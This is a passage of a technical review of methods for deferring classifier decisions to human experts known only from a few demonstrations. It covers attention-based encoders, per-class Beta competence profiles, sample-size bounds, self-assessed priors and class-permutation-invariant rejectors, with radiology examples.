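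### Giving more weight to similar cases

The average also gives every demonstration the same weight, whatever the current case. Tailor and colleagues point out that someone who is a poor decision-maker overall may still be good at cases like the one at hand. They therefore also try cross-attention, a mechanism that computes a separate weight for each demonstration according to its similarity to the current case. In its standard form,

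$$w_b(x)=\frac{\exp\big(u_b(x)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(u_j(x)\big)},\qquad u_b(x)=\frac{\big(W_Q f(x)\big)\cdot\big(W_K f(x_b)\big)}{\sqrt d},$$

$$\psi_e(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_b(x)\,W_V r_b .$$

The system learns the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors whose similarity $u_b(x)$ measures. The weights are positive and add up to one. If all similarities were equal, each weight would be $1/B$ and the result would again be a plain average. Because the weights depend on $x$, an expert's representation now changes from case to case.

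Suppose radiologist F arrives and reads six warm-up scans. The current patient has a chest scan like radiologist C's, with a 0.6 probability of pneumonia. With made-up similarities, the weights would be:

| Warm-up scan | F's answer | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, first | right | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| Chest, second | right | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Chest, third | wrong | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Wrist | wrong | 0.0 | 0.06 |
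| Hip | wrong | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Ankle | right | −1.0 | 0.02 |

In this simplified example, each demonstration's embedding is a single number, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weighted average is 0.44 + 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.72. If the rejector treats this as F's chance of being right, the deferral score is log 0.72 = −0.33. The score for pneumonia is lower, at log 0.6 = −0.51, so the system defers. With a plain average, F's estimated accuracy would be 0.50 and the deferral score would be −0.69, so the system would answer "pneumonia" itself.

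The next patient has a wrist scan. The wrist, hip and ankle demonstrations have similarities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and each chest scan has 0. The weighted average falls to 0.27, so the system defers to F only if the classifier's confidence is very low. F's context set and the network's weights have not changed.

Weighting the average this precisely makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on fewer answers. If F had misread the first chest scan, the weighted average for the chest patient would have been 0.29 instead of 0.72, and the system would have kept the case. In a plain average, one answer out of six moves the estimate by only 0.17. A trained rejector can learn to be cautious about such estimates, but it cannot supply information about chest scans that the demonstrations lack.

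Tailor and colleagues run eight such attention calculations in parallel. Before these, they add a self-attention layer, which applies the same kind of weighting among the demonstrations so that each embedding can reflect the others. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) keeps this arrangement of self-attention followed by cross-attention, but trains it to predict directly whether the expert will be right on the current case.

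### The 2024 image experiments

Tailor and colleagues introduced this approach and tested it on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday photographs), Traffic Signs (43 kinds of sign), and HAM10000 (seven kinds of skin lesion). The context sets contained 50 demonstrations for CIFAR-10 and Traffic Signs and 140 for HAM10000. The baseline was an average-expert system.

All the experts were simulated. Each was always right on one class, or on five classes for Traffic Signs. On every other class, an expert gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed at random. Tailor and colleagues call $p$ the overlap probability and varied it from 0.1 to 0.95. In the instructions released with their code, they say that 0.1 gives specialised experts and 0.95 gives nearly identical ones. They trained each system on ten experts.

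At low overlap, both fine-tuning and the set encoder clearly improved on the average-expert system, with higher expert accuracy on deferred cases and higher system accuracy. The set encoder improved more than fine-tuning. As the theory predicts, all the gains shrank as the experts became more alike. With the one-vs-all loss, expert accuracy on deferred cases again rose, and system accuracy rose in every setting except CIFAR-10 at an overlap of 0.2.

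The sizes of the gains are less clear because Tailor and colleagues published the accuracies in charts, not tables. The charts' scales are marked from 20% to 100% for expert accuracy on deferred cases, but for system accuracy they are marked only from 94% to 100% on Traffic Signs, 85% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 82% to 100% on HAM10000. Expert accuracy on deferred cases can rise a lot while system accuracy barely changes, because a system that defers very few cases can choose them well and still leave most of the classifier's errors uncorrected.

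The way the experts were built also limits how much an ideal system could gain. Take a CIFAR-10 expert who is strong on cats, at an overlap of 0.1. If a random guess can hit the right class, this expert is right 19% of the time on everything else. When the classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a cat, the expert's chance of being right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.919, so deferring gains only 1.9 points. If the image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, deferring gains 9.5 points. Deferring to an expert whose strong class is ships gains nothing on either image. Averaged over the ten possible strong classes, the ideal gain over the classifier alone is about 0.2 points on the first image and 1.9 points on the second. The gains over an ideal average-expert rule are the same, because the average expert would be right only about 27% of the time and the rule would leave both images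 to the classifier. Part of the improvement in the charts may therefore come from an average-expert system that performed worse than the ideal rule, as the one in the two-dimensional simulation did.

### How new were the new experts?

For evaluation, Tailor and colleagues replaced five of the ten training experts with new ones. They paired each test case with one expert picked at random from the resulting ten, so about half of the cases involved an expert seen in training. The charts do not separate these cases from the rest, so a method that did well with familiar experts and badly with new ones could still have a good average.

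Many of the new experts would also have resembled a training expert closely. On CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, two experts with the same strong class and the same $p$ are statistically identical. The paper does not report how often this happened, but a simple calculation gives an idea. If each expert's strong class is an independent random draw, the chance that a new expert shares it with at least one of the ten training experts is

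$$1-\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^{10}\approx 65\%\ \text{on CIFAR-10},\qquad 1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{10}\approx 79\%\ \text{on HAM10000}.$$

Half of the test cases go to familiar experts, so only about 17% of the CIFAR-10 cases and 11% of the HAM10000 cases would then involve a pattern of strengths absent from training. On Traffic Signs, a new expert's exact set of five strong classes would almost never match a training expert's, but each of those classes would have a 71% chance of being a strong class of some training expert.

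These figures depend on the assumption of independent draws. Tailor and colleagues write that they sampled the strong classes "without replacement." If this meant that no two training experts shared a strong class, the ten CIFAR-10 experts would cover all ten classes and every new expert would match one of them. That would be impossible on HAM10000, with ten experts and only seven classes. The phrase more plausibly means that the five strong classes of one Traffic Signs expert are all different.

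Some resemblance between new and training experts is legitimate, since the method assumes that both come from the same population. But these populations contain very few types of expert. A CIFAR-10 expert can be one of ten types, and at low overlap the types are very easy to tell apart. With five demonstrations per class, an expert always gets all five right on the strong class, but has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so on any other given class. Real radiologists who recognise 90% or 70% of pneumonias are much harder to distinguish. The experiments therefore show that an encoder can recognise a familiar type of specialist, but provide little evidence about whether it can assess a new mixture of moderate strengths. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes the method's failures on out-of-population experts to encoders that tie each class to a fixed position in the input.

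Simulated experts can also label any image on demand, so Tailor and colleagues could sample each of the ten experts' context sets from the whole training set. But a hospital would have only the scans its radiologists had read.

Tailor and colleagues also compared the methods under deferral budgets, which cap the share of cases that can go to the expert, at expert overlaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Fine-tuning was competitive with the average-expert system over a range of budgets. So was the set encoder at an overlap of 0.1, where the experts were most diverse, but on Traffic Signs and HAM10000 its results at 0.4 and 0.8 depended more on the budget and it was no longer competitive across the range. This may be because adapting to similar experts gains little, while the extra input still adds noise to the ranking of cases. A hospital whose radiologists have similar strengths and little spare time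 may therefore be better off with the average-expert rule.

### A test of cross-attention

In the three main experiments, an expert's skill depended only on the class, so weighting demonstrations by image similarity could reveal little beyond the expert's per-class accuracy. Tailor and colleagues designed another test in which skill also varied within a class. They grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs, into 20 superclasses of five subclasses each, and the system had to predict only the superclass. Each expert was relatively strong in four superclasses and was always right on three of the five subclasses in each. On the other two subclasses, the expert was right with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed among the 20 superclasses. The context set contained 100 demonstrations labelled only by superclass, so only the images could indicate the subclass.

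At an overlap of 0.1, such an expert is right on all images from three of the subclasses and 14.5% of images from the other two, or 66% across the superclass. Suppose the classifier is right 75% of the time. A system that uses only the expert's accuracy on the superclass keeps every image and scores 75%. A system that can recognise the subclasses defers images from the expert's three strong ones and keeps the rest, scoring 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%. Each expert has only four such superclasses out of 20, so the ideal gain over all images is about three points.

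Cross-attention outperformed the plain set encoder, and outperformed fine-tuning by a larger margin. This is reasonable evidence that similarity between images can carry information about skill that class labels miss. However, the version with cross-attention also had the self-attention layer, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The context sets were also small for this purpose, averaging one demonstration per subclass. If they were random samples, about a third of the subclasses would have had no demonstration.

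Later results suggest that case-specific weighting may have only a small advantage outside a test built to reveal it. According to a published summary of the paper, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* compared Tailor and colleagues' method with and without this weighting, scoring each version by the area under the curve of system accuracy as the deferral budget varies. With new experts from the training population whose accuracy varied strongly between classes, both versions scored 0.78 on HAM10000. On a dataset of blood-cell images, the method scored 0.78 with the weighting and 0.77 without it. The simulated experts also differed from case to case within a class, which should have favoured the weighting.

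### The cost of adapting

Tailor and colleagues measured run times on the CIFAR-100 task, using one consumer graphics card. Training times are for a single pass through the training data, and prediction times are for 5,000 images:

| Method | Weights in the network | Training pass | 5,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert, no adaptation | 11.70 million | 40.5 s | 9.8 s |
| Fine-tuning | 11.70 million | 40.5 s | 248 s |
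| Set encoder | 11.93 million | 149 s | 14.6 s |
| Set encoder with attention | 12.06 million | 163 s | 15.1 s |

How much fine-tuning slows the system depends on how often the expert changes. The run with fine-tuning took 248 seconds, 25 times as long as without adaptation, not counting the search for a suitable step size and number of steps. In Tailor and colleagues' validation procedure, every batch of eight images comes with a new expert and a new context set. If the timing run followed this procedure, the system adapted 625 times, taking about 0.4 seconds each time. A hospital where one radiologist is on duty for a whole shift would adapt the system once and then make predictions at the unadapted speed.

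The encoders' extra prediction time would shrink in the same way. A hospital could store the average embedding for the whole shift. With cross-attention, it could store the individual embeddings and recompute only the weights for each case. The encoders would still take longer to train. At the 100 passes that Tailor and colleagues used, the unadapted system would take a little over an hour, the set encoder about four hours and the version with attention about four and a half. A developer trains the system only once, so for most hospitals run time is a weak reason to prefer either approach. It matters more in a service that switches between many experts from one case to the next.

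### When there is no context set

If a new expert starts work before providing any demonstrations, a system that relies on fine-tuning remains an average-expert system. The set encoder has no such default, because an average over zero demonstrations is undefined. When Tailor and colleagues gave the rejector a vector of zeros in place of $\psi_e$ on CIFAR-10, the system almost stopped deferring, with coverage close to 99%. The more often context sets were missing, the more it used the classifier. Strong and colleagues write that the method falls back on a model of the average expert when there is no context, which is true of fine-tuning but does not fit this result for the set encoder.

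Tailor and colleagues consider it safe not to defer when the system knows nothing about the expert. That depends on the classifier, because the best rule without such knowledge is the average-expert rule, which defers when the classifier is weak enough. If a classifier is right on 55% of difficult scans and the average radiologist on 85%, leaving all of those scans to the classifier lowers accuracy on them by 30 points. The system would make this mistake on a new radiologist's first day, when the hospital might expect it to be cautious.

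The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its description is contradictory. According to the appendix, the test used the most diverse population, with an overlap probability of 0.95. But according to the main text and the code's instructions, 0.95 gives nearly identical experts, and the most diverse setting is 0.1. The system consulted the expert on only about 1% of images. If the overlap was 0.1, the average expert was right on about 27% of images, and a competent classifier should have handled nearly all of them itself. If the overlap was 0.95, the average expert was right on about 96%, and a system whose classifier was right 90% of the time would have lost about six points of accuracy by consulting the expert so rarely.

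The training was also not designed to produce the high coverage. Every expert had a context set during training, so the loss did not constrain the system's response to a vector of zeros, and a different network or dataset might give a different result. Tailor and colleagues suggest training a second system for the average expert and switching to it when the context set is empty. Developers could also replace $\psi_e$ with zeros for a random share of the training cases. All experts would share the zero vector in those cases, so the system would learn the average-expert rule for it. A hospital using this version could put a newcomer on duty immediately and add the demonstrations later.

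## Estimating an expert's accuracy class by class

The set encoder has to learn from a handful of training experts how to turn demonstrations into a useful list of numbers. Strong and colleagues replace this learned step with counting. For each class, they count the cases the expert got right and use the counts to estimate the expert's accuracy and how uncertain that estimate is. These estimates form a competence profile, which serves as the expert representation. Computing the profile requires no training, and a radiologist can read it and dispute it.

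### From counts to a profile

Suppose an expert's context set contains $n_k$ cases of class $k$ and the expert got $t_k$ of them right. The obvious estimate of accuracy is $t_k/n_k$, but it would credit someone who got one case right out of one with perfect accuracy. Strong and colleagues treat the accuracy $\theta_k$ as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and describe the plausible values with a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves with two parameters, whose height at $\theta$ is proportional to

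$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

Before any demonstrations, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and the curve is flat, so every accuracy is equally plausible. A right answer has probability $\theta$, so it multiplies the curve by $\theta$ and raises $\alpha$ by one. A wrong answer multiplies the curve by $1-\theta$ and raises $\beta$ by one. After the whole context set, the distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+t_k,\,1+n_k-t_k)$. The profile keeps its mean and variance for each class:

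$$\mu_k=\frac{1+t_k}{2+n_k},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{(1+t_k)(1+n_k-t_k)}{(2+n_k)^2(3+n_k)}.$$

Suppose radiologist G reads ten old scans of each of three classes:

| Class | Right answers | Mean $\mu_k$ | Standard deviation $\sigma_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Heart failure | 3 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| No disease | 7 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The flat starting curve has the same effect on the mean as adding two demonstrations, one right and one wrong. This pulls every estimate towards one half, so 9 right out of 10 gives 0.83 rather than 0.9. The pull weakens with more demonstrations, and 90 right out of 100 would give 0.89.

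The standard deviation reflects how much evidence there is, which the average embedding could not do. For an expert with four right answers out of five, the profile gives a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16, while for one with forty out of fifty, it gives 0.79 and 0.06.

The profile doesn't record which wrong answers the expert gave. That information isn't needed if the hospital only counts errors, because G mistaking heart failure for pneumonia then counts the same as G mistaking it for a healthy chest. It would be needed if one of these mistakes were more dangerous than the other.

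Strong and colleagues also point out that building a profile takes little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the system builds the profile once per expert, whereas cross-attention has to run once per case.

### Deferring without a trained rejector

The formula for $a(x,e)$, which Mozannar and Sontag also use for a single expert, weights the expert's chance of recognising each label by that label's probability. In general, the chance of recognising a label depends on the case as well as the class. If it depends only on the class, it equals $\theta_k$, and the profile supplies an estimate:

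$$\hat a(x,e)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,\mu_k .$$

The system can then defer whenever $\hat a(x,e)\geq q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is still the probability of the most likely class. This rule, which we call the reference rule, is the simplest that makes full use of a competence profile. It needs a classifier and a table of counts, but no rejector.

Take the chest scan with a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, 0.3 of heart failure and 0.1 of no disease. G's estimated chance of being right is

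$$0.6\times 0.83+0.3\times 0.33+0.1\times 0.67=0.67,$$

which exceeds 0.6, so the system defers. On a second scan, pneumonia and heart failure swap probabilities. G's estimated chance is now 0.52, and the system answers "heart failure" itself.

Removing the most likely class, $k^*$, from both sides of the comparison shows where the benefit of deferring comes from. The system defers when

$$\sum_{k\neq k^*}p_k(x)\,\mu_k\;\geq\;p_{k^*}(x)\,(1-\mu_{k^*}).$$

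The left side is the chance that the classifier is wrong and the expert is right, and the right side is the chance of the reverse. For the first scan, these are 0.17 and 0.10. An expert who recognised every pneumonia and nothing else would be right 60% of the time on this scan, the same as the classifier, so deferring would gain nothing. To improve on the classifier, an expert must also be able to recognise the conditions it ranks second and third.

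If the expert is equally accurate on every class, the sum reduces to that one accuracy, and the system defers whenever the classifier's confidence is at or below it. This is Chow's rule for classifiers that may refuse to answer. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes the best deferral rule as a generalisation of Chow's rule, which uses a fixed cost of refusing instead of a known expert accuracy. The reference rule lies between Chow's rule and the best deferral rule because it lets accuracy vary by class but not by case.

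The reference rule can ignore the variances because a system that aims for the most right answers needs only $\hat a$, the average of the expert's chance of being right over all the accuracies that remain plausible. For the first scan, the standard deviation of G's chance of being right is 0.07, about the same as the margin in favour of deferring. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that deferring is the wrong decision, but it is still the better choice on average. The variances would matter to a hospital that wanted to avoid deferring to someone whose skill is uncertain, or to decide whether G should read more warm-up scans.

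The rule also needs reliable class probabilities. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives the first scan probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 when the true ones are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. G's estimated chance of being right rises to 0.73, which is still below 0.75, so the system classifies the scan itself instead of deferring to G and loses 6.7 points of expected accuracy. A trained rejector might learn to correct for overconfidence, but the reference rule uses the probabilities as given.

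It is unclear whether anyone has tested this exact rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* also uses small assessment sets to select experts without training a deferral rule, but it applies a different criterion. Strong and colleagues pass some of the profile's numbers to a trained rejector. Their main comparison includes Tailor and colleagues' method, an average-expert system and the multi-expert design, but not the reference rule. The simulated experts in that comparison have an accuracy that depends only on the class, which is exactly what the reference rule assumes. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much of their method's performance comes from the trained rejector and how much from the counts.

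### How many demonstrations a profile needs

The trained rejector of Strong and colleagues makes special use of the expert's best class, so they ask how many demonstrations it takes to identify it. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the expert's accuracy on the best class and on the next best. According to their bound, the profile ranks the right class first with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the context set contains at least

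$$n\;\geq\;\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2(\Delta/2)^2}$$

demonstrations of each of the $K$ classes.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent results is far from its expected value. For one class, the share of right answers differs from the true accuracy by $\Delta/2$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2(\Delta/2)^2n)$. If every class's share is within $\Delta/2$ of its true accuracy, the class with the highest true accuracy also has the highest share. Adding up the $K$ failure probabilities and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives the bound.

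For seven classes, a gap of 0.3 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 5.63/0.045, or 126 demonstrations per class and 882 in all. The experiments used much smaller context sets, with 60 demonstrations for four classes, 105 for seven, 120 for eight and 165 for eleven, an average of 15 per class.

The bound is consistent with the experiments because it gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, and fewer may also be enough. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of cases in the best class and 60% in each of the other six, so that the gap is again 0.3. A direct calculation shows that with 15 demonstrations per class, the best class has more right answers than any other class 85% of the time. With 25 per class, this rises to 96%. The bound's number is about five times what this expert needs.

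Part of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold whatever the expert's accuracies are. A larger part comes from requiring every estimate to be within 15 points of the truth, which isn't necessary to rank the classes correctly. If the 90% class were estimated at 95% and one of the 60% classes at 80%, the second estimate would be 20 points off, but the ranking would still be right. Getting every estimate within 15 points would take about 75 demonstrations per class even without Hoeffding's inequality.

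The simulated experts, each with one perfect class as in Tailor and colleagues' experiments, were often easier to identify than this one. With seven classes and an overlap probability of 0.2, such an expert is right on 31% of cases outside its strong class, assuming a random guess can be correct. The chance that it also answers all 15 cases correctly in another class is less than one in a million. At an overlap probability of 0.8, the expert is right on 83% of cases outside its strong class, and at least one other class ties with the strong one in 31% of context sets.

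A tie of this kind would do little harm under the reference rule, which uses all the accuracies and doesn't require identifying a best class. The bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero, but ranking two classes in the wrong order does almost no harm when the expert is almost equally good on both. Good deferral can therefore require far fewer demonstrations than ranking the classes.

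Rare classes are a more practical obstacle. If a condition appears in 1% of scans, a random sample would need about 1,500 scans to include 15 examples, and 12,600 to include 126. A hospital can avoid this by choosing old scans according to their true labels, which doesn't bias the profile because the profile estimates accuracy separately within each class.

The proof has a small gap in how it treats the prior, the distribution that the profile starts from. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the raw shares $t_k/n_k$ but states the result for the means $\mu_k$, which include the prior. This is harmless with a flat prior and equal numbers of demonstrations per class, because the means then rank the classes in the same order as the raw shares. With unequal numbers, the order can change. For example, ten right answers out of ten give a mean of 0.92, while 95 out of 100 give 0.94, even though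 the first class has the higher raw share.

At 126 or more demonstrations per class, the flat prior moves each estimate by less than 0.01, so requiring slightly more demonstrations would repair the proof. A strong prior could move the estimates several times as much. The long-run part of the result holds with either prior, because the prior's weight goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate.

### Starting from the expert's own assessment

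Before any demonstrations, a flat prior gives an accuracy of one half for every class. The reference rule would then defer only if the classifier's confidence were 50% or less. This may be far from the truth about a trained radiologist. Strong and colleagues let the new expert supply a better starting point by stating an accuracy $p_k$ for each class and a confidence $c_k$ in that statement, both between 0 and 1. The prior becomes

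$$\alpha_k=1+c_k\,p_k\,(s-2),\qquad \beta_k=1+c_k\,(1-p_k)\,(s-2),$$

where $s$ is a strength set by the developer. They recommend $s=10$. At that strength, a statement made with full confidence counts as eight imaginary demonstrations, in addition to the two in the flat prior. With zero confidence, only the flat prior remains.

If a radiologist claims 90% accuracy on pneumonia with a confidence of 0.8, then $\alpha=6.76$ and $\beta=1.64$, and the estimate starts at 0.80. Even with full confidence it would start at 0.82, because the flat prior still pulls it towards one half. The formula therefore sets the initial estimate somewhat below a high claim, but it treats honest and inflated claims the same way.

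Demonstrations correct an inflated claim gradually. Write $S=\alpha_k+\beta_k$ for the total strength of the prior and $\mu_{\text{prior}}$ for its mean. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the claim and the record:

$$\mu_k=\frac{S}{S+n_k}\,\mu_{\text{prior}}+\frac{n_k}{S+n_k}\cdot\frac{t_k}{n_k}.$$

Suppose radiologist J claims 95% accuracy on pneumonia with full confidence but recognises only half of all pneumonias. At the recommended strength, the estimate starts at 0.86 and then falls as follows, on average:

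| Pneumonia demonstrations | Weight of the claim | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.74 |
| 15 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.59 |
| 62 | 14% | 0.55 |

Suppose J is also right half the time on the other classes, and the profile estimates this correctly. For the scan with a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, the average estimate of J's chance of being right is 0.64 after five demonstrations, so the system defers and loses ten percentage points of expected accuracy. After 15 demonstrations, the estimate is 0.59, so the system keeps the scan.

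Strong and colleagues also give a bound on the demonstrations needed to overcome a wrong claim. For the estimate to be within $\epsilon$ of the true accuracy $\theta_k$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$n_k\;\geq\;\max\left\{\frac{S\,(|\mu_{\text{prior}}-\theta_k|-\epsilon/2)}{\epsilon/2},\ \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\}.$$

The first term is the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the error from the prior to $\epsilon/2$, and the second is the number needed to limit the error from chance. For J, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the terms are 62 and 738. The bound therefore requires 738 demonstrations of pneumonia alone, and would require as many if J's claim had been accurate. At the recommended strength and 95% confidence, the first term exceeds the second only if the hospital tolerates errors of almost 50 points. The weighted average is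 a better guide to how long a false claim does harm.

To test these priors, Strong and colleagues simulated an expert on the HAM10000 skin lesions who was right on 95% of benign keratosis-like lesions and 40% of lesions in every other class. They gave the system one of three priors and varied the number of demonstrations. The accurate prior placed the expert's expertise in the correct class, with a confidence of 0.9. The wrong prior placed it in a different class with the same confidence, and the third prior was flat. The two informative priors had a strength of 15, higher than the recommended 10.

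The accurate prior improved system accuracy, averaged over all deferral budgets, by about as much as 50 demonstrations. The wrong prior lowered it when the context set was small, but the harm faded quickly as demonstrations accumulated. The formulas suggest why it faded. The class that the wrong prior treats as the expert's strong one starts at 0.88, while the class on which the expert is actually strong starts at 0.50. With four demonstrations per class, 28 in all, the average estimates are 0.77 and 0.80 respectively, so the true strong class is already ahead.

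The experiment shows that the formula works as intended, but it provides little evidence on whether radiologists can assess themselves well enough to use it. The accurate prior matched the expert's true accuracy to the percentage point, and the wrong one assigned high accuracy to a class on which the expert was poor. Neither prior represents someone who overrates their skill on every class by 15 points. That person would receive too many deferrals, and no single class would stand out as suspicious. Results from one simulated expert also can't show how often a self-assessment helps.

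A hospital with records of earlier radiologists could instead set each class's prior from their average accuracy on that class. With no demonstrations from a newcomer, the reference rule would then treat them as an average expert in each class. If the newcomer comes from the same population, this would be a more cautious default than a flat prior or the newcomer's own opinion.

### What a class average hides

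The profile has one accuracy for each class, so it cannot represent an expert who is good at only some cases within a class. Strong and colleagues concede that the profile may give a coarser view of an expert than a detailed learned embedding.

Suppose radiologist H recognises 95% of pneumonias in adults and 45% in children, and the two groups are equally common. H also recognises 80% of healthy chests in both. With enough demonstrations, the profile shows 70% for pneumonia. On a scan with a 0.75 probability of pneumonia and 0.25 of no disease, the estimated and actual chances are:

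| Patient | H's estimated chance | H's actual chance | Reference rule | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.725 | 0.9125 | keep | defer |
| Child | 0.725 | 0.5375 | keep | keep |

The reference rule keeps every such scan and is right 75% of the time. A rule that used the patient's age would defer the adults' scans and be right 83% of the time.

More demonstrations would not correct the estimate. After 1,000 pneumonia cases, the standard deviation of H's accuracy would be only about 0.01, but the estimate would still be 25 points too low for adults and 25 too high for children. The standard deviation measures the uncertainty that comes from seeing few cases, not how much H's skill varies from case to case.

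The same problem can arise without any identifiable subgroup. A classifier tends to be unsure about faint or atypical signs, and these may be hard for the expert too. Suppose a radiologist recognises 90% of pneumonias overall but only 60% of the faint ones. The reference rule would use 90% even for the faint cases, which it is most likely to defer, so it would overestimate the radiologist's accuracy where the decision is closest. Strong and colleagues' main experiments could not reveal this error because their simulated experts were equally likely to be right on every case within a class.

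In principle, cross-attention can avoid both problems because it gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble the current case. In Tailor and colleagues' test with superclasses, a profile would have combined an expert's accuracy on strong and weak subclasses into one number, while attention could use the images to tell the subclasses apart. But attention has to learn from the training experts which similarities matter, and its estimates are noisier.

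If a hospital already suspects where an expert's skill varies within a class, it can split the class there and count each part separately. Suppose H reads 20 pneumonias and gets 14 right, 9 out of 10 in adults and 5 out of 10 in children. A single count gives a mean of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Separate counts give 0.83 for adults and 0.50 for children, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14. The split loses little precision here and reveals most of the difference between the two groups. Splitting again by scanner and by severity, with two levels each, would leave two or three scans in each group, too few to estimate accuracy well.

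## Making the deferral rule independent of class names

A network that takes a competence profile as input normally has a separate weight for each position in the profile, so what it learns about experts who are strong on class 3 may not carry over to an expert who is strong on class 5. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, the revised version of Strong and colleagues' paper, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It attributes the failure of earlier methods on out-of-population experts to this design and proposes hiding the class names from the rejector.

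### How a rejector comes to depend on class numbers

Suppose a task has five classes, and every training expert specialises in class 1, 2 or 3 and classifies 30% of class 5 scans correctly. For scans to which the classifier assigns a high probability of class 5, a simplified rejector computes the deferral score $b+w_5\mu_5$, where $\mu_5$ is the expert's estimated accuracy on class 5, and $b$ and $w_5$ are learned in training.

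Since $\mu_5$ is 0.3 for every training expert, the training data determine only the sum $b+0.3\,w_5$. If that sum is −1.2, then $b=-1.2$ with $w_5=0$ gives the same training loss as $b=-1.8$ with $w_5=2$. A new expert who is right on 95% of class 5 gets a score of −1.2 from the first rejector and 0.1 from the second. If the top class score is −0.51, the first rejector keeps the scan and the second defers it.

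In practice, the estimates of $\mu_5$ would vary a little around 0.3 by chance. This variation doesn't predict whether an expert is right, so training would push $w_5$ towards zero and the system would ignore the newcomer's strength. It would also learn a large weight for class 3, where the training experts did differ. Tailor and colleagues' set encoder could have the same problem, because the layer that converts labels into numbers has separate weights for each class.

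Strong and colleagues looked for this problem in a system that they trained with Tailor and colleagues' method on retinal scans with four classes. The two training experts specialised in classes 2 and 3. In a two-dimensional map of the learned expert representations, two new experts with other specialities fell within the training experts' clusters. For one scan that the classifier assigned to class 2, the deferral score for one of the new experts exceeded the highest class score by 0.42, so the system would have deferred to someone with no special skill in class 2. With Strong and colleagues' own method, the deferral score was 0.95 below the highest class score.

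This fits the diagnosis but is weak evidence for it, because it concerns only one dataset and one scan. The mapping software also positions new points relative to a fixed map of the training points, so it would tend to place a new kind of expert near an old cluster even if the original representations were far apart.

### Why names should not matter

Suppose a hospital renumbers its conditions and changes the numbers everywhere at once, in the true labels, the classifier's outputs and the expert's answers. Write $\pi(k)$ for the new number of class $k$, and mark quantities after the change with a prime. The probability that belonged to class $k$ now belongs to class $\pi(k)$, and so does the expert's chance of recognising that class. The expert's chance of being right is therefore

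$$a'(x,e)=\sum_k p'_{\pi(k)}(x)\,P(m'=\pi(k)\mid x,\,y'=\pi(k),\,e)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,P(m=k\mid x,\,y=k,\,e)=a(x,e).$$

Consistently renaming the classes reorders the terms of the sum but doesn't change its value, $a$. The classifier's highest probability, $q(x)$, also stays the same, because the maximum doesn't depend on order. The comparison $a\geq q$ therefore gives the same best decision. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* calls this change a coherent relabelling and proves that a standard encoder is not invariant to it for general values of its weights.

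A simple rejector with the score $b+\sum_k w_k\mu_k$ shows why. If classes $i$ and $j$ swap numbers, the score changes by

$$(w_i-w_j)(\mu_j-\mu_i).$$

This is zero for every expert only if the two weights are equal. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the loss forces them to become equal. They might still end up nearly equal if the training experts had every kind of speciality. The theorem therefore shows that the symmetry is not guaranteed, but some trained encoders may break it only slightly.

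The symmetry lets a rejector apply its training on class 3 to a newcomer who is strong on class 5, even though changing only the expert, and not the classifier or the labels, is not a coherent relabelling. Suppose a training expert is perfect on class 3 and right on 30% of everything else, while the newcomer is perfect on class 5 and otherwise the same. Swapping the numbers 3 and 5 everywhere gives the newcomer the training expert's profile, and turns a scan with a 0.6 probability of class 5 into one with a 0.6 probability of class 3. A rejector that respects the symmetry and receives only the profile and the class probabilities must therefore treat both situations alike.

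### The six numbers

Strong and colleagues' rejector is a small network that receives neither the image nor the full profile. Let $k^*$ be the class that the classifier considers most likely, and $k_e$ the class with the highest mean in the expert's profile. The rejector receives

$$z(x,e)=\big(p_{k^*},\ p_{k_e},\ \mu_{k^*},\ \sigma^2_{k^*},\ \mu_{k_e},\ \sigma^2_{k_e}\big).$$

The rejector receives the classifier's confidence in two classes, the classifier's own top class and the expert's best class, along with the mean and variance of the expert's estimated accuracy on each. The system looks up the two classes anew for each case and expert but does not give the rejector their names.

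Take radiologist G, whose profile has means of 0.83 for pneumonia, 0.33 for heart failure and 0.67 for no disease, and a scan that is probably heart failure. The hospital then renumbers the three conditions:

| Class number | Condition before | Probability | G's accuracy | Condition after | Probability | G's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.83 | heart failure | 0.6 | 0.33 |
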